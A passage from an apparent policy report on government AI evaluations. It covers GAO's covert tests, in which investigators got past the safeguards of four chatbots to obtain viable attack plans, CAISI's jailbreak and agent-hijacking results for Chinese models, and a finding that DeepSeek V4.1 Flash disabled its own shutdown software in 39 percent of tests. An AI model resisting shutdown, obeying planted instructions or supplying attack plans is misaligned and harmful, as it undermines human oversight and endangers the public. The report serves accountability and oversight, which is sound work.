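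Cairncross's office also joined in asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and it receives the customer lists that officials use to clear early partners. A developer that asked CAISSI to check one of the office's judgements would be asking people who report to Cairncross. They might still disagree with him on the technical point, but he could influence whether the developer learned of the disagreement.

Some critics told the Associated Press that they feared the opposite, that the White House might soften findings to please the industry. If outsiders suspect this, a favourable reassessment helps a developer less, because customers and foreign governments may not believe it. Others thought the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A developer might also benefit if the people who tested its model could explain the results directly to the decision-makers.

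OpenAI tried to influence who would assess its models before it had any result to dispute. In June it urged officials to preserve CAISI's power and publicly called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the centre was capable of sophisticated testing. OpenAI presumably preferred a civilian body it already knew to a review run by security agencies. The later changes suggest that its lobbying had limited success.

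Private evaluators could test a model instead, but they often lack the security clearances to repeat a classified test. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reported that Rep. Josh Gottheimer made this point in November while calling for mandatory reviews. Six companies have promised the White House external auditors, and CNA reported that on 3 December they agreed to have internal controls and independent board committees working by the end of January 2027. These measures do not fill the gap because they check the companies, not the government's findings about their models.

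### Access for UK AISI

UK AISI could provide a non-US government's opinion if developers give it their models in time. It did not test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a September letter to a parliamentary committee, but said the institute had tested Astra before its release.

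Anthropic's explanation was that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* reports that the company had also written, in its announcement post, that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. This suggests that Anthropic wanted wider access and was waiting for officials to agree, though it didn't say who had first decided on a US-only release.

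On 24 September Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. A senior US official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

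That claim is hard to check. UK AISI had tested the safeguards on Fable 5 before its launch in June, and it tested Astra too. Both tests fit the policy if US agencies finished testing first each time, but nobody has published the dates. Bloomberg called the request a change of policy.

Some coverage presented the companies as the ones refusing. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) ran under the claim that Anthropic had "declined to submit a model" for the second time in a month. The article linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which launched on 22 September. But Politico had described a request to wait for US testing, which is a delay and not necessarily a permanent ban.

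A developer refuses on its own account if it is free to share a model and prefers not to. It is complying with another government if it would share the model but for that government's request. The two look the same to UK AISI, which goes without the model either way. On the public evidence the September cases divide as follows:

| Model | Did UK AISI test it before release? | Likely explanation |
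|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | OpenAI cooperated with both governments |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | No | Probably compliance with US wishes, though Anthropic may have chosen a US-only release itself |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Reportedly not | Possibly compliance, but neither company confirmed it |

The difference matters to Britain because each case calls for a different remedy. If the company itself is refusing access, ministers can bargain with it, for example by offering better protection for its secrets. If it is obeying Washington, they have to persuade the US government instead. A British law demanding access would then leave the developer facing conflicting demands from the two governments.

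Nobody has reported a legal order behind the request, so compliance was still a choice. According to Enikos, Politico described the companies as having to choose between UK AISI and displeasing the White House. After the suspension of Fable 5, they had good reason to take that displeasure seriously. Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's report and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, so neither has said publicly whether it objected.

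The order of testing could also disadvantage developers. If UK AISI can start only after the US review, the developer must either wait longer to launch or launch without the British results. UK AISI's quick results on GPT-5.6 suggest that even a few days of testing might expose a flaw in time to fix it.

The British government said that UK AISI was continuing to work closely with both companies and the US government, and its officials played down the effect. It had few other options because it had no power to demand a model. In October, Conner still listed as an open question whether the confidential framework bars sharing models with foreign governments. The White House had not publicly answered that question by early December.

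UK AISI continued to publish findings about advanced models in August and September, and no developer appears to have rebutted them publicly. The companies may have accepted the findings, or they may have disputed them privately, which is easier with a body that relies on their goodwill for access. They also had little to gain from a public dispute, because UK AISI cannot delay a launch and a rebuttal would draw attention to the reported weakness.

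## Government tests made without the developer's cooperation

Officials can test some models without the developer's consent, by opening an account like any customer or by downloading published weights. The developer can respond to the result only afterwards. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for the US Congress, opened accounts to test four chatbots in 2026. CAISI has downloaded and tested several Chinese models since 2025.

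### Covert tests of four chatbots

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI tools. In spring 2026, GAO investigators posed as ordinary users of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT without telling the developers. GAO dated its report 16 October and released it on 18 November.

According to MeriTalk (2026), GAO chose the four platforms using survey and web traffic data. GAO randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that GAO ran one test per platform. Each test involved many prompts, and investigators sent one platform more than 300.

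Every platform had some protections, such as refusing requests or removing information, but investigators got past them each time and had usable information within 12 hours of testing. They combined it with outside sources and their own experience to make attack plans, then checked the plans through research, site visits and experts. GAO called the results "largely viable" but did not claim that a real attack would have succeeded. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) lists some errors, including inaccurate maps and an attack date that matched no scheduled event.

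GAO withheld its prompts and did not reveal which platform produced which plan. This spared each company individual blame but also prevented any company from showing that its product had done better than the others.

CAISI often tests models with safeguards reduced or removed, whereas GAO tested the finished products as paying customers use them. GAO's results therefore also reflect how quickly each company noticed suspicious use. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. A suspension that late might help police find an attacker, but it wouldn't stop the attacker from getting the plan. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, though GAO couldn't tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

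### The companies' written replies

GAO ran covert tests long before it tested chatbots. Its *Investigative Operations*, from 2007, describes a "corrective action briefing" at which investigators tell the tested organisation what they did and suggest remedies if necessary. In its 2026 chatbot report, GAO made no recommendations because it was examining private products, not a government programme. But it gave the companies a limited right to be heard by printing written comments from all four in the report and answering some of their objections.

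FedScoop, MeriTalk and IBTimes UK report these exchanges:

| Company | Objection | GAO's reported answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The tests don't support comparisons among platforms | Agreed, and accepted that the trials were too few for statistical significance |
| Anthropic | GAO had no baseline for what a user could do without AI | A controlled comparison would be useful, but measuring any speed advantage was outside the report's scope |
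| OpenAI | The report doesn't always separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own | The methodology gives more detail, and ChatGPT did supply usable information |
| Google | GAO tested earlier models | None reported |
| SpaceXAI | GAO used paid US accounts, which carry less risk than free or foreign ones | None reported |

Anthropic's strongest objection is about the baseline. Like the company's defence of Fable 5 in June, it concerns capability gain. GAO accepted that the details were "not novel", but wrote that plans which "could have taken weeks or months" took hours, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). GAO had not measured that difference, which it could have done by giving a second team the same task with an ordinary search engine and timing both teams. Anthropic's objection therefore weakens the claim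 about speed, but not the finding that the safeguards failed.

OpenAI and GAO measured failure differently. OpenAI reviewed 325 responses and acknowledged that three fell short of its policies. If all three were among the 325, under 1 percent of the responses failed. GAO looked at whether investigators ended up with a usable plan, and on ChatGPT they did. Both findings can be right, because an attacker can ignore hundreds of refusals and keep the few answers that help. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director who discussed the tests with FedScoop, made a similar point about a company he didn't name. He said about a third of its responses had been refusals, but "we got the nefarious information that we were after".

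OpenAI also replayed the requests on GPT-6 Astra and reported that the newer model refused the prompts behind those three responses. No independent party checked this result. A replay tests only the original wording, but an investigator who was refused could rephrase the request.

SpaceXAI's argument may explain why Grok's filters were looser for these accounts, but it does little to show that the result was unrealistic, because an attacker in the United States can also buy a subscription.

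All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. Some of these improvements were probably unrelated to GAO's work, because the developers didn't know about the tests at the time. A dated list of changes would show which came after GAO contacted the companies. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes a letter in which Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards.

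Replying was easy for the companies and put the limits of the tests on record, but it did not change GAO's conclusion or ease Hassan's concerns. She is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January and plans to devote one of its first hearings to AI risks. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reports that OpenAI repeated its defence to ABC News, saying GAO had tested "an older version of ChatGPT". That was true, but developers replace their models so often that they could say the same of almost any audit that takes months to publish.

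### What a few trials can prove

One successful bypass proves that a bypass is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often another attempt would work, even if every attempt so far has succeeded.

Suppose investigators attack one chatbot three times under the same conditions and succeed each time. The observed success rate is 100 percent, but the true rate could be much lower. A 95 percent exact interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. Its lower limit is the rate p at which three straight successes would happen only 2.5 percent of the time:

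p³ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.292

The interval therefore runs from about 29 percent to 100 percent. With more trials, all of them successful, it narrows:

| Successes | Trials | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 29.2% to 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 69.2% to 100% |
| 36 | 36 | 90.3% to 100% |

GAO ran one test on each platform, so the top row applies to each platform's result. The platforms were different products tested in different scenarios, so combining them into four successes in four trials, with a lower limit of about 40 percent, would not give a rate that describes any of them.

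Comparing chatbots is even harder. Investigators might break one chatbot in all three attempts and fail all three times on another. If the two were equally secure, the three successes and three failures could fall in 20 equally likely arrangements, two of which would put all the successes on one chatbot. A split this extreme would therefore occur by chance 10 percent of the time, too often to meet the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance.

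Anthropic was right about the statistics, but GAO's main finding didn't depend on them. The finding is also consistent with Anthropic's statement to GAO that it designs safeguards "on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated". The tests would have been more informative if GAO had repeated them often enough to estimate how much skill and time a bypass usually takes. The 12-hour limit gives only a rough idea, and GAO acknowledged that the time could vary with the user's experience.

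### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's tests involve far more trials, but they raise harder questions about what officials choose to measure. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. On 30 September it published results for three of DeepSeek's open-weight models. CAISI compared them with four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, and reported that:

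- (i) the best US model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best;
- (ii) DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8 percent for the US models;
- (iii) agents built on that model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task, an attack known as agent hijacking;
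- (iv) DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives;
- (v) one US model cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance.

Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the cheaper model as OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

Lutnick said the results proved that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) highlighted the phrase "adversary AI". Such language gives a Chinese developer reason to suspect that officials wanted a particular result, though it does not show that any of the numbers are wrong.

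CAISI's later reports were more mixed. CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and CAISI (2026) returned to DeepSeek with V4 Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a third Chinese developer. All three included findings that the developers might have been glad to quote:

| Model | Less favourable finding | More favourable finding |
|---|---|---|
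| Kimi K2 Thinking | Behind even older US models on cyber and software tasks carried out by agents | The most capable Chinese model when released |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the US frontier | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2 | Never refused in ten tests of exploit development | Never hijacked by any of the publicly available attacks tried |

In July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the model scored 32.2 percent overall, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for top US models that the assessment did not name.

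### Disputes over the method

A report reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC criticised CAISI's 2025 cost comparison for using the prices developers charge for access over the internet, although DeepSeek's users can run the models on their own machines. It added that DeepSeek had cut those prices by more than half with newer versions, which CAISI had not tested. Running a model locally isn't necessarily cheaper, since hardware and electricity also cost money, but CAISI's finding applies only to the models it compared and to customers who pay by use. CAISI's more favourable result for V4 Pro doesn't prove the earlier figure wrong, because it compared different models.

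DeepSeek's and CAISI's figures for V4 Pro also differ. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI placed it near GPT-5, which was eight months old. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 91. On PortBench, a non-public software test that CAISI built, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60.

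Models sometimes do better on public benchmarks because similar questions appeared in their training data. DeepSeek may also have chosen to report tests that suited its model. Or PortBench may give extra weight to skills that US developers have focused on. CAISI partly addressed suspicion about its own choices by fixing its overall set of benchmarks before it saw the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score to check that it was running the model correctly.

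To turn such scores into a lag in months, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability of success is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then rescaled the abilities so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent. CAISI gave five subject areas equal weight. If it had given more weight to mathematics, where the models are nearly level, the gap would probably have narrowed.

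Safeguard tests of open-weight models are also limited because the results depend on who hosts the model. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra filters, but tested US models with the filters that ordinary customers get. This fairly represents what a company gets when it hosts GLM-5.2 itself, though CAISI acknowledged that Z.ai's own online service might produce different results. CAISI also pointed out that anyone who hosts an open model can remove its trained refusals, so the tests show only how easily a user can misuse the model through prompting.

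### How far an outsider can retest

Outsiders can download the Chinese models CAISI tested, but they can't repeat every test. PortBench and CAISI's hijacking test are private, which keeps the tasks out of training data but prevents others from checking them. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI also measured Anthropic's and OpenAI's capabilities with some safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer can't do. Nobody can rerun the US side of the Kimi K3 comparison without knowing which models it included. Anthropic had an easier time retesting Amazon's finding about Fable 5 because it had both the report and the model.

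Outsiders can still run their own tests. In November 2026 the Israeli company A Security tested how well seven models could find flaws planted in web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of them in every run, more than any of the models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, and at a far lower cost per flaw. The result shows that a model behind on CAISI's overall scale can lead on a practical task. It doesn't refute CAISI's measurements, because the test used newer Chinese models than those in CAISI's reports, ran them inside A Security's own system, and included no Anthropic model.

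Independent tests can also add to a developer's problems. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October without the company's help. Because the group is Chinese, DeepSeek could hardly attribute its findings to American rivalry. According to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), in 39 percent of tests the model disabled software meant to shut it down after it was warned that shutdown was imminent. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2 percent.

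### What silence costs an open-weight developer

CAISI presented its results for GLM-5.2 alongside claims from Z.ai's launch announcement, which were not a reply to CAISI's findings. The assessment has no section for a developer's reply, so a developer that wants to answer CAISI must publish its own rebuttal or leave it to others to respond. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Fangcun's results, but that does not show that it has a policy of not commenting.

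A developer probably loses little by not responding to a government's claims about price and everyday quality, because a business can try the model and measure both. Members of the House Homeland Security Committee and their co-authors (2026) found in November that companies across the US economy already used Chinese open-weight models widely. They attributed this to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the frontier. CAISI's warnings hadn't stopped companies from adopting the models, although adoption might have been higher without the warnings.

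Not responding is riskier for developers when the findings concern security. Few customers can build their own test for agent hijacking, so many will rely on CAISI's published ratio of 12 to 1 even if later models do better. GLM-5.2's stronger result suggests that an improved model can answer criticism better than a statement can, at least if officials test the model and publish the results. But there is no evidence that Z.ai made the improvement because of CAISI's earlier criticism.

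A successful rebuttal could also hurt the developer. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many people in Washington still believe China is catching up, although evaluations have consistently shown that its models are behind. If DeepSeek proved that V4 Pro matched the best US models at cyber tasks, it might win customers, but it would also strengthen the case for restricting its products. The company therefore has less reason to dispute a finding that its models are eight months behind than a finding that they are unsafe.

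The House report recommends tracking where Chinese models are in use and setting lasting rules for them. If lawmakers act on that, a developer that leaves a security finding unanswered could lose US customers, even though CAISI can't ban anything itself. Some authorities can restrict a service directly, as Italy's did with DeepSeek, so a developer that ignores them risks restrictions as well as damage to its reputation.

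## Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon and the limits on suing over export controls

Anthropic sued in March 2026 to make the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, withdraw its designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. The department was judging a supplier and had not tested a model or reviewed a release. The case is relevant to this report because a frontier developer challenged a national-security finding, winning in one court and losing in another. Anthropic had fewer legal grounds for challenging the export controls on Fable 5 three months later.

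### How a contract dispute became a security finding

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such warfare and that surveillance laws were written without AI's capabilities in mind. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

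On 24 February the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the models without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the threatened designation treated Anthropic as a danger, while the threat to use the Act treated it as essential to national security.

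Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Both men made their announcements on social media, before officials had written the analysis meant to support the designation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, produced a four-page memo the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the designation on Tuesday 3 March.

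### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company excluded under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. The other law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, provides no such route, so Anthropic challenged the designation under that law in a California district court. It filed both cases on 9 March.

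| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the risk is | Sabotage or subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, unwanted functions, theft of data or other manipulation |
| Court | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result by December 2026 | Anthropic won | The government won, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing |

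Anthropic made four main claims in California:

- (i) Officials had punished it for its public statements, in breach of the First Amendment.
- (ii) They had given it no notice and no chance to answer first, in breach of the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process.
- (iii) The designation did not fit the law's definition, skipped required steps and lacked evidence.
- (iv) Trump had no power to order every agency to drop the company.

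The government replied that the dispute was about a contract, not speech. The Pentagon said it had lost trust in a supplier that questioned how the military used its products, and that judges should defer to its predictions about security. It also argued that any procedural mistakes were harmless and that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration afterwards. *Pentagon Defends Anthropic Security Risk Label At DC Circ* (Setty, 2026) reports that the government took the same position in the D.C. Circuit, arguing that Hegseth had acted well within his discretion.

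Michael's memo claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic replied in sworn statements that a model does not change once it is running on Pentagon systems, that the company cannot access it there, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every new version before use. The government had no evidence to the contrary and dropped the claim, arguing instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

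The California case required officials to file their record, and Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only because it sued. In the dispute over Fable 5, by contrast, officials never had to answer Anthropic's technical rebuttal.

### The rulings so far

On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It suspended the section 3252 designation and both social media directives. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, but the two sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

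Anthropic sought similar protection in Washington, but on 8 April three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the FASCSA designation, though they agreed to hear the case quickly (*Order*, 2026). According to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of a court managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

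On 27 August Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a hearing. She also found the designation unlawful, because section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage and Anthropic had merely insisted openly on contract terms. The Pentagon conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring its contractors from all business with Anthropic. The main claim Anthropic lost was the fourth, about the president's power.

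On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court (en banc). It argues that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026).

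The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December.

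### Why the courts reached opposite results

The rulings differ partly because the two laws are worded differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not dispute Lin's reading of section 3252, but held that FASCSA, unlike that law, does not require a hostile motive. The majority found it sufficient that Hegseth could reasonably fear that Claude might refuse a task during an operation and that people might die as a result. Henderson thought FASCSA did require malice.

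The courts also drew different conclusions from the same events. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that Anthropic had fixed the problem promptly and that nothing suggested the agency was dissatisfied. The D.C. Circuit treated the refusals as evidence that Claude could be unreliable. They also disagreed about an Anthropic executive's questions about one military operation. Lin gave the questions little weight because Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

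The wording of the laws doesn't explain the disagreement over motive either. Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority saw no connection between the designation and Anthropic's public advocacy, and thought a refused contract term fully explained it. Lin had more direct evidence of hostility because she was also judging the posts by Trump and Hegseth, which attacked the company's politics. But Hegseth made both designations on the same day and from the same record, so it's hard to see how only one was retaliation.

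The courts also split over procedure. Both accepted that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Lin refused to call the omissions harmless, because Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information, but the D.C. Circuit called them harmless. If the full court leaves that ruling in place, a developer could prove that officials denied it a legally required hearing and still lose.

The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that after the September ruling, officials could use FASCSA against any US supplier whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the trade association CCIA objects to the uncertainty for contractors. Developers also face conflicting pressures, because the Pentagon excluded Anthropic partly over what Claude might refuse to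 do, while the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 because it might comply with requests it should refuse. A company can reduce the conflict by giving the military a separate version with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic already did, but it would still have to give up any contractual limits the Pentagon rejects.

### What the designation cost and what suing gained

Within days of Trump's post, the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had stopped using Claude. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year to Anthropic, replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would remove between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients and cut its total 2026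 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

Anthropic made that forecast while seeking an injunction, and the full measures were never in effect long enough to test it. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown, but Lin replied that growth after March is weak evidence about the harm because her injunction was in force by then.

The injunction is the clearest benefit Anthropic got from suing. It came 27 days after Trump's post and lifted the ban on civilian agencies and on defence contractors' unrelated dealings with the company. It did not require anyone to buy Claude. Lin later made the protection permanent. The National Law Review reported no further action in that case when it covered the September ruling.

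Anthropic did not regain the Pentagon's own business. The FASCSA designation lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its contracts, and the Pentagon had set a 30 September deadline for ending all work that involved Anthropic. Mondaq notes that contractors need to remove Claude only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the government "only had to win once", and Anthropic's victory in the other case doesn't remove the risk that this loss creates for businesses that rely on Claude in federal work.

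The lawsuit also brought Anthropic some unexpected allies. The Clearinghouse's list of filings includes briefs from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union and employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reported that former CIA director Leon Panetta joined at the rehearing stage. The America First Policy Institute says it filed the only brief supporting the government in Washington. Its lawyer Joel Thayer argued that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but can't embed itself in military systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations. The majority of the judges sided with the government despite the wider support for Anthropic.

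The lawsuits did not stop other officials from working with Anthropic. Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation that they were "very close" to a contract. On 17 April, Amodei had talks at the White House about using Mythos, and according to news reports at about that time, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to deploy it. Some officials may have resented being sued, and that could have contributed to the mistrust before the Fable 5 order, but there is no direct evidence of this. Officials' complaints in June were mostly about foreign access to Mythos and about the bypass.

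### Why the Fable 5 order was harder to challenge

Lin based much of her ruling on the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law that lets courts set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary, breaks required procedures or exceeds the agency's powers. In this ordinary form of US judicial review, the judge checks whether the evidence in the agency's record supports the decision.

In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. 4821), Congress exempted what officials do under the Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review and its rules on hearings and rule-making. The usual justification is that officials may have to act fast on secret intelligence and that foreign policy is not a matter for judges.

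Anthropic's public objections to the evidence, the standard and the procedure would therefore have been weak in court. Under the ordinary test, a judge could have asked Lutnick for his evidence and why he rejected a narrower measure. Under the 2018 Act, a judge probably could have asked those questions only if they bore on a claim that can still be brought.

The Act requires a hearing before officials impose a civil penalty. Anthropic could in theory have obtained a hearing by ignoring the order and waiting for the Commerce Department to seek a penalty. But that would have exposed the company and its staff to criminal prosecution, which few companies would risk to get a hearing.

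The March injunction didn't help either. Although the Commerce Department was a defendant in the California case, Lin had blocked only the measures taken in February and March, and she expressly left officials free to take any other lawful action.

### The claims that remained

Section 4821 does not mention the Constitution, and courts are reluctant to assume that Congress meant to bar constitutional claims. Courts will also hear a claim that officials plainly exceeded their powers. Anthropic could have tried at least four arguments against the June order.

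Anthropic could have argued that the licence requirement exceeded the government's authority because a customer who sends prompts to Fable 5 receives text, not the model, so nothing is exported. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over the internet was not in itself an export. Anthropic could also have argued that a fear of foreign military intelligence does not justify requiring a licence for every foreigner in every country.

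These points are reasonable, but the legal test is hard to meet. In *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that the 2018 Act did not allow officials to restrict it over human rights abuses. The D.C. Circuit held that a challenger must show that officials broke a clear and mandatory limit, which the company failed to do. Lutnick could have answered that a leading AI model is unlike rented computing power, and that a foreign intelligence service could open an account from anywhere. Anthropic would have lost if a judge found both readings of the law plausible.

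**Due process.** In *Hesai*, a case Lin cited, the D.C. Circuit held that before the Pentagon lists a business as a "Chinese military company", officials must give notice, disclose their unclassified evidence and let the company reply in writing, unless they show a particular need for urgency. Older rulings on terrorist listings had required much the same. The *Hesai* decision, issued in August 2026, would have helped Anthropic more if it had come in time.

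Such a claim requires both damage to reputation and the loss of a legal right. In *Hesai*, the government published the label, whereas Lutnick wrote privately and Anthropic itself announced the order. The lost right is also less certain than the right to compete for federal contracts, because the Supreme Court held in 1904, in a case about imported tea, that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. Officials could also more plausibly claim urgency in June than in March, since they were responding to a reported bypass in a model already on sale, though that excuse for withholding the details would have weakened as the days passed.

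The remedy would probably have been modest too. In *Hesai*, the court sent the listing back for a fair procedure but left it in force. A similar ruling would have given Anthropic the written reasons it wanted without putting Fable 5 back on sale.

The retaliation argument succeeded in California because Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's views in the same posts that announced its punishment. Lutnick's letter is not known to contain similar language, and Sacks denied that earlier quarrels had played any part. Anthropic's public objection of 12 June can't have caused the order, because it came afterwards. Internal messages linking the order to the Pentagon dispute would have strengthened the claim, but Anthropic would first have needed a judge to order their release.

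In the 1990s, developers of encryption software argued that export licences for source code restricted free speech. A Ninth Circuit panel agreed in *Bernstein* in 1999, but the court withdrew the decision to rehear the case and never issued a new one. The comparison with Fable 5 is loose because source code is something people write and read, while Fable 5's customers were buying a service. A judge might still accept that the text a model produces for a user has some protection as speech.

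### Appealing to the bureau or applying for a licence

A company can also appeal inside the Commerce Department, under Part 756 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It has 45 days to explain in writing why the decision harms it and should change, and it can ask for an informal hearing. Part 756 does not cover appeals against regulations, but Lutnick's letter applied to one company, so that company could probably appeal it.

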